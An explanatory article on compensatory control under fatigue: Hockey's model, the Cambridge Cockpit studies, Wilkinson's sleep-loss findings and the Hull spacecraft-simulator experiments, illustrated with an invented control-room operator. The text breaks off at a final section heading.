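# Compensatory control and the shift to low-effort strategies under sustained workload

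## Why does tired people's work often look as good as before?

Under strain, people keep on track toward a goal by putting in more effort, changing their method or giving up lesser goals. Psychologists call this compensatory control. The new method is often a low-effort strategy, which needs less planning, memory or checking but usually leads to more errors or risk. Researchers have studied the process mostly in pilots, plant operators and others who work long hours on demanding equipment. The British psychologist Robert Hockey built the best-known model of it to explain why tired people's main results often do not get worse.

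In *The Operational Consequences of Sleep Deprivation and Sleep Deficit*, a review from a US Navy research unit, Johnson and Naitoh looked at 36 to 48 hours without sleep, the range that aircrew are most likely to experience. Laboratory studies had found losses in performance on certain tasks, but operational studies had found no consistent loss. They gave most weight to the kind of task, the setting and the individual.

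Long hours of work present the same difficulty. Frederic Bartlett, the Cambridge psychologist who directed much of Britain's wartime research on tired pilots, thought it extraordinary how long a fit person could keep doing skilled work before any notable change appeared. In *The effects of flying upon human performance*, Bartlett (1949) attributed any deterioration in a fit and interested crew member during a flight of ordinary length to either the design of the job or something other than the work itself. He still accepted that such changes were common and occurred on ordinary transatlantic flights.

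Tired people's performance often holds steady, but far from always. *Fatigue in Aviation*, a review, reports that several studies found flight performance falls significantly after 24 hours awake, and that in one survey more than 80% of pilots said fatigue had affected their flying.

### The terms, in one control room

For example, an operator working alone at night in the control room of a chemical plant has to keep a reactor's temperature inside a safe band. This is her primary task, the one whose result she treats as most important and tries to protect. She also logs a pressure reading every 15 minutes and acknowledges alarms as they sound. These are secondary tasks, which have lower priority.

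Workload means the demands a task makes at a given time. A plant operator's workload is light at two in the morning, when the plant is running steadily, and heavy at three, when the feed changes and four alarms sound together. Mental effort is the deliberate use of attention and control to meet those demands, and people find it taxing. Effort doesn't have to rise with workload, because the operator can meet a heavy workload with little effort if she is willing to let the temperature drift.

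Time on task is how long the operator has worked without a break. Fatigue is tiredness and reluctance to make further effort. More time on task often brings more fatigue, but Hockey (2013) argues that work people choose for themselves rarely tires and often energises them, so hours alone are a poor guide to fatigue. Sleepiness is the urge to sleep, which grows the longer she is awake and the later it gets. A rest or a change of job may relieve fatigue, but a sleepy person needs sleep. If the operator slept well and then did six hours of tedious paperwork, she would be fatigued but not particularly sleepy. At the start of a night shift, after a day when she could not sleep, she might be sleepy but still quite willing to work.

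Neither state is the same as a fall in performance, meaning a worse result on some measure of the work. People often confuse the three, and official definitions have added to the confusion. *Prediction of Pilot's Reaction Time Based on EEG Signals* reproduces the International Civil Aviation Organization's definition, which describes fatigue as a physiological state of reduced performance capability that results from sleep loss, time of day or workload. Bartlett went further and counted as fatigue all the changes in performance that seemed to come from continued work. It makes little sense to ask whether a fatigued person can perform as well as before if the definition of fatigue already includes the decline. Fatigue is also hard to measure. Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA (2019), concluded that it has many aspects and that no single measure of it exists.

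### The Cambridge Cockpit

One of the first close studies of skilled work in tired people came from Bartlett's laboratory during the Second World War. Feiner (2017), in *Flying Fatigue in Twentieth-Century Britain*, traces it to Bartlett's dissatisfaction with the usual experiments, in which people repeated a simple mental or muscular act for a long time. He could learn from these how far the work deteriorated, where it paused or sped up, and when it finally collapsed, but he wanted to see how a skill changes, and perhaps breaks down, while someone goes on using it. He asked his colleague Kenneth Craik for an experimental cockpit, and Craik had one ready by early 1940.

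*World War II and other historical influences* (Waterson, 2011) describes how Craik took a real Spitfire cockpit with its controls intact and fitted it with an instrument panel that the experimenter could operate mechanically. The pilot flew by those instruments alone, as he would in cloud. Pencils drew four lines beside a central reference line on paper that moved at a little over four feet an hour, so the researchers could review a whole simulated flight and see how the handling had changed, not only how it ended.

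G. C. Drew reported the main results in December 1940. He found that pilots set themselves a "progressively easier task" as they tired. His clearest example, quoted by Feiner, is the sideslip needle, which shows whether the aircraft is sliding sideways through the air. A fresh pilot counted the needle as central if it stayed within two or three degrees of the vertical. Later he accepted five degrees, then ten, and in the end he let the needle swing from side to side and was perfectly satisfied. Drew believed that pilots relaxed this standard unconsciously. He also saw tired pilots stop reading the panel as a whole. They broke flying into its parts and responded to a reading with the first standard correction that came to mind.

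Bartlett summarized the findings in 1943 and described the changes in rough order. Timing slipped early, and until pilots were very tired, they were much more likely to do the right thing at the wrong time than to do the wrong thing. They also stopped noticing signals at the edge of the task, which had little to do with their main job of keeping the aircraft steady. In 1942, D. Russell Davis, using a different trainer, likewise saw pilots forget things they had to do only occasionally. The quarter-hourly log entry in the control room is one such task.

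Bartlett noticed that a tired operator tended to think his work was improving. This happens because he comes to accept larger errors. A pilot who counts only swings beyond ten degrees as errors will count fewer than one who counts those beyond three, even if the needle is moving more. Davis's subjects did generally notice that something had become harder, but they blamed the machine, and four of them grew irritable. Bartlett added that tired people's accounts of their own failures became less and less accurate. Asking workers how a shift is going is therefore a weak check on their performance.

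The researchers also warned of "end deterioration", a rise in errors towards the end of a flight. Drew reported that timing worsened by 150 to 200%. Bartlett described a tired man close to home as having an "almost irresistible tendency to relax", because the danger seemed to be over. That sounds more like a change in willingness than a loss of ability. But the pilot has also been working longest by then, so Drew's figure is not enough to tell which it was.

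The main score did get worse, since the needle swung further, but the losses would have been easy to miss with a cruder measure, such as whether the pilot completed the flight. Tiredness was only one cause of error. Waterson notes that Davis, after later simulator experiments, put part of the blame on badly designed instruments and controls. The psychologist Donald Broadbent, who flew during the war, recalled an aircraft with two identical levers under the seat, one for the flaps and one for use at the end of the landing run, which even a rested pilot could confuse. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science returned to the experiments from 2014 to 2016 in a project called *Interpretation of the Cambridge Cockpit Experiments*, which began from signs that German and American psychologists had reached different conclusions about pilot fatigue in the same years as the Cambridge work.

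### Wilkinson's contrast

In 1964 the psychologist Robert Wilkinson showed that the effect of lost sleep depends on the task. People who had lost sleep did 20 minutes of repetitive responding to signals and 30 minutes of inspection, the kind of watching on which even rested people tend to miss more as time passes (the vigilance decrement). Towards the end of both tasks, impairment was almost complete. But the same loss of sleep did not affect tactical decisions in a complex, realistic and absorbing exercise, even towards the end of an hour's continuous work.

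Wilkinson proposed that sleep loss harms performance more the more complex a task is and the less interest, incentive and reward it offers. He suspected that incentive had the larger influence, and his own results are hard to explain otherwise. The tactical exercise was complex enough that performance should have suffered if complexity were the only factor. He thought performance held up because the complexity was interesting.

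This predicts that after a bad day's sleep, the control-room operator may do badly at watching a steady temperature line at three in the morning but deal well with a failed pump at four.

A reward cannot replace lost sleep, so if interest or reward can restore a sleepy person's score, that person probably had spare capacity that they did not use on the dull task. The contrast between Wilkinson's tasks is not enough on its own to support this inference, because the tasks differed in length, content and scoring as well as in interest. A score for tactical decisions may just be less sensitive than a score for missed signals.

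Later reviews cast doubt on the idea that fatigue spares decision-making. *Efficacy of Fatigue Countermeasures on Cognitive Performance and Operational Safety*, a review of research on military pilots, cites recent meta-analyses in which sustained sleep restriction and disrupted body clocks substantially impaired decision-making, attention, reaction time and working memory. *Cognitive Framework for Aircraft Piloting* reviews 14 studies and reports that tired pilots responded more slowly, had poorer hand-eye coordination and found it harder to switch between tasks, but the evidence did not consistently show harm to memory or to the ability to hold back a response. The two reviews therefore disagree about working memory. *Fatigue in Aviation* also lists long-term memory among the abilities that suffer most noticeably, which the 14 studies do not support. Wilkinson's result still holds in that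 the damage is uneven across tasks, but it is doubtful that absorbing decisions escape it entirely.

### What a single score leaves out

Suppose the plant judges the operator only by the percentage of the night that the reactor stays within two degrees of its target temperature. On Monday, she is rested and scores 100%. She keeps the temperature within half a degree of the target, fills in the log completely, and occasionally checks the main temperature reading against a second gauge.

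She sleeps badly before each of the next three shifts but scores 100% on all of them. On Tuesday she works exactly as she did on Monday. On Wednesday she is less careful and lets the temperature drift by as much as 1.8 degrees, but the permitted band is too wide for this to affect her score. Drew's pilots similarly got worse within their own widening limits. On Thursday she holds the temperature to half a degree again, but only by concentrating so hard that she goes home with a headache, and she leaves gaps in the log and never looks at the second gauge.

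The trouble is partly one of arithmetic. The score depends on the workload, on the operator's condition, on how much effort she spends and on the method she uses:

score = f(workload, condition, effort, method)

A supervisor who knows only the score and the workload can't work out the operator's condition, effort and method. A tired operator can get the same score as before by trying harder, or by finding an easier method that happens to work that night. Bartlett distrusted simple measures for a related reason. In skilled work, each action changes the instrument readings, which guide the next action, so a trained operator is always preparing for what will probably come next. He concluded that neither a single part of the performance nor the finished product could measure how efficiently the person was working. An operator who has stopped looking ahead may get the same result as long as nothing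 unexpected happens.

Tired people sometimes complete as much work as before by taking longer over it. In *Dynamic changes in work/rest duty cycles in a study of sleep deprivation*, Babkoff, Thorne and colleagues kept ten people awake for 72 hours and gave them a set of perceptual and cognitive tasks every hour. The set was meant to take about 30 minutes, leaving the rest of the hour free. As the study went on, the time people took over the tasks rose at an accelerating rate, and it rose most on the longer tasks. The extra time came out of their rest, so a count of completed sets would not have revealed the slowdown until the free half hour ran out. Sustained work can also slow people who haven't lost sleep. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* describes an experiment in which people took significantly longer over their tasks after about an hour of simulated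 air traffic control.

Measuring the brain as well does not automatically solve the problem. According to *Fatigue in Aviation*, sleep loss has similar effects on different people's brain scans, but their scores on cognitive tests vary a good deal. The review suggests that some people may be less vulnerable, perhaps for genetic reasons, or that their brains may be compensating.

The difference between Tuesday and Thursday matters most when something breaks. If the main temperature sensor sticks on Tuesday, the operator has a fair chance of noticing when she looks at the second gauge. On Thursday she would keep holding the false reading steady, and she would have little effort in reserve for the emergency that followed.

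A steady score is not evidence of hidden strain. The claim that tired people kept their scores up by straining or by doing other parts of the work less well needs its own evidence, such as missing log entries, slower work, a cruder method or signs of strain. If researchers look for these with measures that could have detected them, and find none, then "unaffected" is the better description.

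## How does Hockey's model explain protected performance?

Hockey set out the compensatory control model in a 1997 paper on how people manage their performance under stress and high workload. He built on theories by Broadbent and by Daniel Kahneman, who had linked attention to effort. In the model, people adjust their work to meet goals, much as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. Unlike a thermostat, they can also decide how hard to try and whether to keep the goal. When conditions get worse, they usually maintain the most important result and let something else get worse instead.

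### From routine control to a choice

The operator in the chemical plant aims to keep the reactor within two degrees of its target temperature. She compares the gauge with the target, makes a correction if there is a gap, and looks again to see whether it worked.

On a quiet night she can do this out of habit. The model's lower loop handles this routine regulation using well-learned skills, and *Hybrid framework of fatigue* (Borghetti, Curley and colleagues, 2024) describes the effort involved as having no appreciable cost. Training lets her handle more of the job this way. *Human Skill Maintenance in Complex Work Environments* (Sauer, 1997) points out that practice improves performance directly and also makes the work more automatic and less demanding.

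At three in the morning the feed changes, four alarms sound together, and the operator's usual corrections no longer bring the process back to its target. In Hockey's model, the effort monitor detects that routine control is failing and that meeting the goal will now take more effort. Control can then pass to the upper loop, where a supervisory controller selects a response.

There are two basic options. She can try harder until the result meets the goal, or she can lower the goal until the result is good enough. The discrepancy that drives the whole system is

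gap = goal − result

and either change will close it. This is why a person who has relaxed a standard can feel just as much on target as one who has worked harder. Drew's pilots, who ended up satisfied with a needle that swung from side to side, had closed the gap by moving the goal.

The operator might lower her goal because effort is unpleasant and she wants to be comfortable as well as perform the task. Borghetti and colleagues describe the model as a conflict between these two motives. Extra effort maintains her performance but causes strain and discomfort. If she lowers her goal instead, she protects her wellbeing but lets her performance fall. She can also give up a goal altogether, according to the summary of the model in *Quantifying the Motivational Effects of Cognitive Fatigue Through Effort-Based Decision Making*.

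In Hockey's model, an operator with several tasks doesn't have to lower every goal. She can neglect the pressure log and still keep the temperature on target. Sauer thought this was why large losses on the primary task were rare at work. A severe breakdown has serious consequences, so people try to reduce their effort on other tasks.

The word "decides" may suggest more deliberation than there is. Sauer, whose doctorate Hockey supervised, noted that the model generally emphasised conscious choice but made little explicit reference to whether people adjust on purpose. He thought people probably know when they are trying harder. They may not know that they have stopped looking at a gauge, especially if scanning the panel has become automatic. An operator who hasn't noticed a skipped check can't warn the next shift about it.

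### The effort budget

The effort budget is the most effort a person is currently willing to put into a task, which can be far less than they could manage in an emergency. In *Separating the effects of task load and task motivation*, Earle, Hockey and colleagues compare it with an idea from the motivation researcher Jack Brehm, who distinguished potential motivation, the most effort someone would put into a goal, from the effort they actually put in from moment to moment.

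Below the limit, effort mostly follows demand, so the operator works harder when the reactor becomes harder to control. At the limit she has to make a choice. If R is the effort that her present goals and methods require, and B is her budget, the rule is roughly this:

- If R ≤ B, she carries on as before.
- If R > B, she either raises B or brings R down by changing her method or giving up a goal.

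The value she places on the goal strongly influences B. According to Earle and colleagues, people may raise the budget when a task still matters to them, and may leave it unchanged or cut it when the goal has lost its value or they feel increasingly tired. People also judge how hard the goal will be to reach, partly from experience of similar situations. Kalsbeek and Schmidtke had earlier described a similar "willing to spend" capacity, with a reserve for unexpected demands.

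A budget of this kind would explain Wilkinson's contrast between dull and absorbing tasks if his sleepy volunteers did put more effort into the absorbing one.

Researchers can try to change the effort budget directly. In a simulation of a spacecraft's air supply, Earle and colleagues told some of their 28 participants that valuable scientific experiments depended on very stable conditions, and asked them to keep their effort high. These participants reported more effort than the others, and their fatigue rose more steeply as the load increased, although they didn't rate the work as more demanding. This fits Hockey's view that fatigue comes from the effort people commit and only indirectly from the demands they face. But participants rated their own effort and fatigue, so those told to try hard may also have felt that they ought to report being tired.

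Control over the work also matters. *Toward a Hybrid Passive BCI for the Modulation of Sustained Attention* describes Hockey and Fiona Earle's argument that effort is an optional response to a task. They tested it in simulated office work, varying time pressure and people's freedom to schedule their own tasks. That freedom changed how closely fatigue followed workload. Earle and colleagues report that demands and effort are strongly related when people have little control. An operator who can postpone the log until the alarms stop can meet a heavy workload without exceeding her effort budget.

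### Where the cost goes

Hockey listed four kinds of latent decrement, which are losses that primary-task scores do not show. Each may result from keeping performance on the primary task steady.

In secondary-task failure, the operator neglects lower-priority duties, for example by leaving gaps in the log or acknowledging an alarm late. Her attention may also narrow, as it did in the tired pilots Bartlett described.

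Strategic adjustment is a change in how she does the work. She might stop predicting where the temperature will be in ten minutes and react to the gauge instead. This is a low-effort strategy because she no longer has to keep the reactor's recent history in mind. Sauer described such changes as a shift from a proactive to a reactive approach. Reacting may work well until something happens faster than she can respond.

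Compensatory costs are the strain of trying harder. A worker feels tense and uncomfortable, and her body releases stress hormones such as adrenaline. By trying harder, she may do everything the job requires, including keeping the log. Sauer warned that this response is likely to harm health and wellbeing if prolonged.

Fatigue after-effects appear when the work is over. For example, an operator who has kept a reactor steady all night chooses an easier and less careful method on a new task than she would have chosen when fresh. Researchers can miss this if they stop measuring at the end of the shift. To detect it, they need a follow-up task that is sensitive to differences in effort.

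The four can occur together, and the borders between them depend partly on how the researcher divides up the job. For example, an operator might skip a verification step, such as reading a second gauge to check the first. The same omission is a secondary-task failure if the plant lists the check as a separate duty, but a strategic adjustment if the check is part of the normal way to control temperature.

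Sauer also listed four patterns but grouped them differently. The first was a visible fall in primary-task performance, which Hockey's list of latent decrements excludes by definition. The second, strategic adjustment, included neglected secondary tasks, lowered goals and easier methods. The last two, compensatory costs and after-effects, are the same as Hockey's. Later in the thesis, Sauer separated cuts in monitoring from the neglect of a secondary task because he thought the neglect was much more likely to harm performance.

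### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody can measure effort this precisely. In each work cycle, the operator adjusts the temperature, which is her main task, and then checks the reading against a second gauge. Her effort budget is 100 units per cycle. When she is rested, the main task takes 60 units and the check takes 30, so she can do both for 90.

When she is tired, the same result on the main task takes 80 units, and the check still takes 30. The total is 110, which is 10 more than she is willing to use.

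| What she does | Effort per cycle | What it costs | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises her budget and does both | 110 | Strain and discomfort | Unchanged |
| Drops the check | 80 | All protection from faults that only the check can reveal | Unchanged unless there is a fault |
| Checks in two cycles out of three | 100 on average | A third of that protection | Unchanged unless there is a fault in an unchecked cycle |
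| Keeps the check but gives the main task only 70 | 100 | Accuracy | Worse |
| Finds a simpler main-task method that needs 70 | 100 | Some margin for error | Unchanged in easy cycles, perhaps worse in hard ones |

If she raises her budget, she needs only 10 extra units per cycle, which may be bearable for an hour but perhaps not for a whole night. If she drops the check, she saves 30 units when she needed to save only 10, and ends up 20 units below her budget. Checking two cycles in three leaves less of the budget unused because it averages 100 units per cycle, but it works only if she can tolerate 110 units in the cycles with a check. She would also have to remember which cycles to check, which takes some effort.

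Whether dropping the check is worthwhile depends on how often it matters. Suppose that in 20 out of 1,000 cycles the main gauge has a fault that she can discover only by looking at the second one, and that the check catches 90% of these faults. She catches 18 faults and misses 2 if she checks every time, but misses all 20 if she never checks. In the other 980 cycles, the check doesn't change the outcome.

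Missed faults have therefore risen tenfold, but the share of cycles without a missed fault has fallen only from 99.8% to 98%. A supervisor looking at the overall score could easily mistake this drop for ordinary variation. The intermediate policy of checking a random two-thirds of cycles would miss about 8 faults.

The operator gets little warning. If faults occur at random in 2% of cycles, a night of 30 cycles has about a 55% chance of containing none. On such a night she skips every check without consequence, and she may reasonably begin to feel that checking is a waste of time. Over 1,000 cycles, checking takes 30,000 units of effort and catches 18 faults, or almost 1,700 units per fault. That is a poor use of effort if a fault spoils a little product, but a very good one if it can cause an explosion.

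Sauer described a cut in monitoring as a calculated risk of this kind, in which the person saves effort and hopes that nothing critical happens in the meantime. In his simulator experiments, people facing excessive demands mostly cut monitoring first. He also noted that an adjustment may suit the individual but not the organisation. The operator feels the 30 units in every cycle, while much of the harm from a missed fault may fall on other people.

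### How Hockey revised the account of fatigue

In the 1997 model, fatigue appears mainly as an aftereffect of sustained effort. Borghetti and colleagues note that this version didn't specify exactly how stress and fatigue were related. Hockey gave fatigue a much larger role in a 2011 chapter and in his 2013 book, where he developed his motivational control theory. The theory kept the basic choice between more effort and lower goals, but gave fatigue a function in that choice.

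The 2011 chapter presents fatigue as one aspect of a general system for managing goals, and *Cognitive control, motivation and fatigue* (2022) starts from this idea. In the book, Hockey treats fatigue as an emotion that helps people manage their goals. As Earle and colleagues summarize it, fatigue stops people from becoming fixed on unrewarding activities and encourages them to withdraw from the current goal so that others can take its place.

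In Hockey's theory, fatigue interrupts thoughts about the goal and gives the person a chance to reconsider whether more effort is worthwhile, according to *Effect of the subjective intensity of fatigue and interoception on perceptual regulation*, a study of sustained physical activity. After watching a steady temperature line for two hours, a reactor operator may start to think about the book in her bag. If the reactor still matters more to her, she can return to it with greater effort, which will tire her further; otherwise, she may start reading.

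At least one later paper, *The Impact of Coursework Demand and Learning Engagement on Mental Fatigue*, attributes to Hockey the view that energy resources and motivational control together produce fatigue. This does not fit his revised theory. In his 2013 book, Hockey concluded that fatigue is best understood as a way to control motivation, and he rejected the view that it is a loss of energy or resources. The 100 units in the example are therefore a limit on effort that the operator can change, not a supply she has at the start of each cycle.

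Hockey's model is easy to mistake for a theory of limited fuel because researchers close to it used that language in the 1990s. Sauer called resources the substance that fuels thinking, and he expected people to rely less on extra effort during long exposure to stress because the supply was limited. But he also criticized ordinary resource theories for ignoring people's ability to release more energy when they badly needed it. There was already some tension, then, between the idea of a supply that runs down and the idea that people control how much they use. Hockey's later work resolved it in favour of control.

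The two views differ on whether a reward should help a tired operator. A bonus should not help if she has run out of something she needs, but it might quickly restore her performance if she is tired because the work no longer seems worth the effort. *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources* cites experiments in which strong enough incentives led people to make an effort despite their fatigue.

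That is evidence against a completely empty store, but it doesn't rule out one that is running low. *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources* proposes that fatigue is a warning that glycogen, a stored form of sugar, will run out if people keep using it at the current rate. Because the warning comes before the store is empty, a tired person could still respond to a bonus. Both theories treat fatigue as a signal, but they differ on its cause, which for Hockey is the declining worth of the present goal compared with the alternatives.

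### Could any result count against the model?

A critic might say that the model can explain any result. If the reactor is steady but the log has gaps, the operator gave up a secondary task. If the log is also complete, she tried harder. If the temperature drifts, she lowered her goal, and if nothing changes at all, the work was within her effort budget. David Navon made a similar complaint about resource theories in 1984, arguing that a theory of limited resources explained no more than a theory of unlimited ones.

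Sauer conceded that Hockey's model is not meant to predict exactly how performance will degrade, because the individual largely controls which parts of it decline. The model makes only general predictions about which tasks, or features of a task, are more likely to be affected.

He also listed seven factors that might affect the outcome. Three concern the job: how serious a breakdown would be, whether there are less critical duties to neglect, and whether a poor result can be traced to a particular person. Three concern the individual: mood, commitment to the goal, and motivation to meet the required standard. The seventh is the length of exposure to the stress. Sauer thought it might be possible to predict the effect of a single factor fairly accurately, but extremely difficult or even impossible to predict their combined effect. After six experiments, he judged the model very useful for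 guiding research and designing work, but of limited use for predicting what a person would do.

The term "primary task" is also open to interpretation. If the operator keeps a perfect log while the temperature drifts out of its band, a defender of the model could reply that the log must have been her real priority. This might be true, as Sauer gave several reasons why workers do not follow the official order of priorities. The employer may never have made it clear, or workers may disagree with it, lack the skill for the most important task, or avoid that task because it is dangerous or boring. But a researcher who infers the priorities from the results can never find a case in which the primary task suffered while a secondary task was protected.

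The objection that Hockey's model can't be tested is right about explanations that people make up after seeing the results. It is less convincing against the model's general claim that protecting performance on the main task causes strain or poorer performance elsewhere, because researchers can set up conditions in which that claim could fail.

Researchers could, for example, ask people to rank their tasks before the work starts and check that the ranking affects their behaviour when they are fresh. If the same people repeatedly did worse on their top-ranked task under strain while maintaining their performance on lower-ranked ones, with no sign that their priorities had changed, this would contradict the claim that people protect what matters most to them.

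A steady main score with none of the four latent decrements would also count against the model. The workload would have to be heavy enough that rested people could meet it only with noticeable effort, and the measures sensitive enough to detect all four decrements. A single null result might only mean that the task was too easy. If null results continued under heavier loads, the model would be wrong about those tasks.

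The most informative test might be to block one way of saving effort and see whether something else changes. Suppose the control system will not accept a new temperature setting until the operator has entered the reading from the second gauge. The operator in the invented example can then no longer save 30 units by dropping the check, so she has to accept more strain, find a simpler method or let the temperature control get worse. If tired operators did the compulsory check properly and none of these followed, it would be hard to see what the effort budget was limiting.

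The model also predicts that fatigue should follow effort rather than demand when the two don't change together. Earle and colleagues tested this prediction. If their two groups had reported the same fatigue at each level of load despite different levels of effort, the result would have counted against Hockey's model.

These tests can show whether a cost exists and whether it shifts when conditions change. A supervisor could not use them to predict that one operator will skip the second gauge and another will go home with a headache. To make such predictions, researchers would need to measure the seven factors beforehand and specify how they combine.

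### Attempts to make the model computational

Hockey's model lacks some of the detail needed for a computational version, which would have to state its rules exactly and so should leave less room for explanations after the fact. Borghetti and colleagues point out that the 1997 version doesn't specify how the competition between task and comfort changes with time on task. In the 2013 version, Hockey suggests that brief lapses may act as breaks and refresh a person's control, but he says less about how fatigue builds up during work without a proper rest.

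To fill this gap, the researchers combined Hockey's ideas with an existing computer model of fatigue by Bella Veksler and Glenn Gunzelmann. That model runs in ACT-R, a system for simulating human thought. At each moment, the simulated person performs an action only if its utility, or expected value, exceeds a threshold. Utility falls with time on task, and when it drops below the threshold, nothing happens for some tens of milliseconds. As these gaps, called microlapses, accumulate, responses become slower. The threshold also falls over time, but this only partly compensates for the loss of utility.

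Veksler and Gunzelmann compared their model with data from a simple reaction task. The share of responses slower than half a second rose from 1% early in the task to more than 5% by the end, and the model reproduced this rise closely. But motivation was only one part of the model's starting utility, and the model had no separate desire for comfort that competed with the task.

In their hybrid model, Borghetti and colleagues treat microlapses as very short visits to Hockey's comfortable, off-task state. The rules that reduce utility and lower the threshold work much like his effort monitor, since they govern movement between work and rest. The hybrid follows Hockey in viewing these movements as strategic trade-offs between benefits and drawbacks. In its other parent theory, the computer model, changes in alertness are a general property of the mind with no strategy behind them.

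The researchers also needed to track motivation from moment to moment. They recorded electrical activity from the scalp during a short vigilance task and used high-frequency gamma oscillations, which are fast rhythms, at the front of the brain as their indicator of motivational control. They then built two computer models that included this signal. Both matched people's performance at least as well as the model with microlapses alone.

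This gives some support for including a changing motivational signal, but it doesn't show that gamma activity measures motivation. Gamma power did not correlate with the rise in response times during the task, and Borghetti and colleagues concluded that the relation between brain activity and behaviour was not enough to capture all the effects of fatigue. A single vigilance task also can't test the part of Hockey's model most relevant to protected performance, because participants have no second task to neglect.

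To cover that part, a computer model would need a value for each goal, an estimate of the effort each method takes and a rule for when to raise the effort budget. *Cognitive control, motivation and fatigue* proposes one possible basis for such a rule. In its model, an area in the middle of the frontal lobes calculates an action's net value from its reward, the effort it takes and the person's fatigue. In the control room, the operator would keep checking the second gauge as long as checking it had a higher net value than skipping it. Researchers could test the rule by changing the reward, the effort or the fatigue separately and predicting beforehand when she will stop.

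## What gives way while the main task holds up?

To find out what people give up under strain, researchers need a job whose parts they can score separately. In the 1990s, Hockey's group at the University of Hull built one, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Sauer calls it AMT in his thesis, and later papers call it the Cabin Air Management System, or CAMS. Earle and colleagues later used it for their experiment on motivation.

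### How the simulator works

Automatic controllers keep the cabin's oxygen, pressure and carbon dioxide within set limits. Later versions added temperature and humidity. Most of the time the operator only has to watch, but she has to take over by hand if a controller fails, a valve blocks or the cabin leaks. Conditions keep changing whether or not she acts. Her score on the primary task is the percentage of time the cabin values are outside their limits, so lower is better.

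Her secondary tasks are to click on each alarm as soon as it appears, avoid wasting oxygen and log every fault she finds, with its cause. Another is to record the levels in the gas tanks every four minutes, to within five seconds of the right time. No signal reminds her, so this tests whether she can remember to do something at a set time while busy with something else.

The simulator hides its readings until the operator clicks on them, and the computer stores the time of every click. Researchers can therefore count how often she looks at the cabin readings, even when doing so doesn't affect the result. A click does not prove that she took in what she saw. The computer also records every correction she makes, and she rates her effort, fatigue and anxiety by marking a line from 0 to 100.

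### One night without sleep

In the first experiment with the simulator, 16 people, mostly postgraduates in science and engineering, trained for six hours and then worked four two-hour sessions. They slept normally before two sessions and stayed awake all night in the laboratory before the other two. In each condition they worked once with an open interface, which gave them every reading and control at any time, and once with a restrictive one, which unlocked the key readings and the controls only during an alarm. Session order differed between groups, and everyone had at least four days to recover after a sleepless night.

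Performance on the primary task held up after a sleepless night. The cabin values were out of range 13.2% of the time, compared with 12.5% after a normal night, a difference well within chance. The score was sensitive enough to change, since it got much worse during the harder faults.

People's methods changed after a night without sleep. They looked at the cabin readings less often and made slightly more corrections (0.38 a minute, compared with 0.34). The whole increase came from switching equipment on or off, not from adjusting the settings of the automatic controllers. To choose a new setting, an operator has to predict how the system will respond, but she can switch a pump on or off by reacting to the latest reading.

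Sauer thought that sleep-deprived operators might have adopted a riskier strategy of waiting for alarms instead of checking for problems. This could also explain the extra corrections, since someone who checks less often will find each problem further advanced. Waiting for alarms is a strategic adjustment in Hockey's terms, and a fairly clear example of a low-effort strategy. But the drop in checking was only just statistically significant, and Sauer tested more than a dozen measures, so it would be weak evidence on its own.

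The change in effort was clearer, as this table of his results shows:

| Measure | Open, rested | Open, sleepless | Restrictive, rested | Restrictive, sleepless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort (0–100) | 42.6 | 52.8 | 39.7 | 49.1 |
| Fatigue (0–100) | 36.4 | 61.6 | 31.1 | 59.9 |
| Tank levels recorded on time | 39.6% | 33.3% | 29.9% | 28.7% |
| Faults correctly identified | 71.8% | 58.7% | 62.5% | 64.3% |

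Ratings of effort rose by about ten points with either interface. The secondary tasks suffered less than Sauer had predicted. Sleep loss had no reliable effect on the timing of the tank records or on the amount of oxygen used, and people rarely missed a record completely. A sleepless night also did no more harm during difficult faults than during easier ones, contrary to his prediction. He concluded that most people had tried to keep every task going rather than sacrifice the less important ones. The experiment showed two of the latent decrements on Hockey's list, strain and the use of a cruder method, but little neglect of secondary tasks.

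### Did the interface make the difference?

Hockey, David Wastell and Sauer published the experiment in 1998 and reported that sleep loss did harm only with the restrictive interface. The fuller results in the thesis are more mixed.

Alarm response times are consistent with the published claim. People took an average of 14.5 seconds to acknowledge an alarm with the restrictive interface and 7 seconds with the open one. When people were sleep-deprived and used the restrictive interface, they took about twice as long as in the other three conditions. But some of the delay was deliberate. Participants admitted in interviews that they had put off acknowledging alarms because the alarm gave them full access to the system. A slow response could therefore mean that an operator was neglecting a secondary task or breaking a rule to do the primary task better.

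The results for fault identification show the opposite pattern. With the open interface, the share of faults that people identified correctly fell from 71.8% to 58.7% after a sleepless night. With the restrictive interface, it didn't fall. Each session contained six faults, so people using the open interface missed slightly less than one extra fault each. That is a small number, but an unidentified leak in a spacecraft could be serious.

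Sauer thought that the open interface helped only people who were alert enough to use it. Rested operators could investigate whenever they liked and find a fault early, but sleep-deprived operators with the same freedom did no better than people whose access was restricted. This is plausible because the open interface helps only when operators look without being told to, and sleep-deprived operators looked less. To confirm it, researchers would have to show that the individuals who looked less were also the ones who missed faults.

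Whether the primary task held up depends on how fault diagnosis is classified. In his general description of the simulator, Sauer lists diagnosis as a primary task alongside control of the cabin air, but in the sleep experiment he treats the fault log as a secondary task. If diagnosis is primary, the fall means that part of the primary task got worse. In his defence, the log measured record-keeping as well as diagnosis, and an operator who understood a fault might have failed to write it down.

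The claim that harm was confined to the restrictive interface is therefore too strong. It fits the alarm responses, but sleep loss reduced looking in general, and fault identification dropped only with the open interface.

### Night work, noise and isolation

The Hull group found a similar pattern in a laboratory simulation of occasional night work (Sauer, Wastell, Hockey and Earle, 2003). People largely protected their performance on the primary task, but they made more effort, used less demanding ways of gathering information and did worse on secondary tasks.

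Noise had a similar effect on people who had not lost sleep. In a three-hour session with 25 participants, Sauer found that noise changed how people sampled information and made them worse at remembering the tank records, but did not affect their control of the cabin. The tank records are the task most like the quarter-hourly log in the chemical plant, and he considered them the most vulnerable of the secondary tasks.

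He also gave the simulator to crews living in isolation, some of them on mock space missions. An expedition wintering in Antarctica used a simpler version. The crews' performance showed no serious breakdown, though there were some signs of strain. Field studies like these are closer to real work, but it is harder to tell what caused a result. A crew that practises the same task for weeks may get better at it, which could hide some of the harm from isolation.

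Zhang, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Simulated Spaceflight Operations Under Sleep Deprivation and Confinement*, summarize a later review by Sauer of studies using the simulator. None of these studies found a decline in performance on the primary task, though some found declines on particular secondary tasks. The findings are consistent, but much of the work comes from the same small group of researchers, and all of it used one simulator.

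### Sleepy operators who checked more

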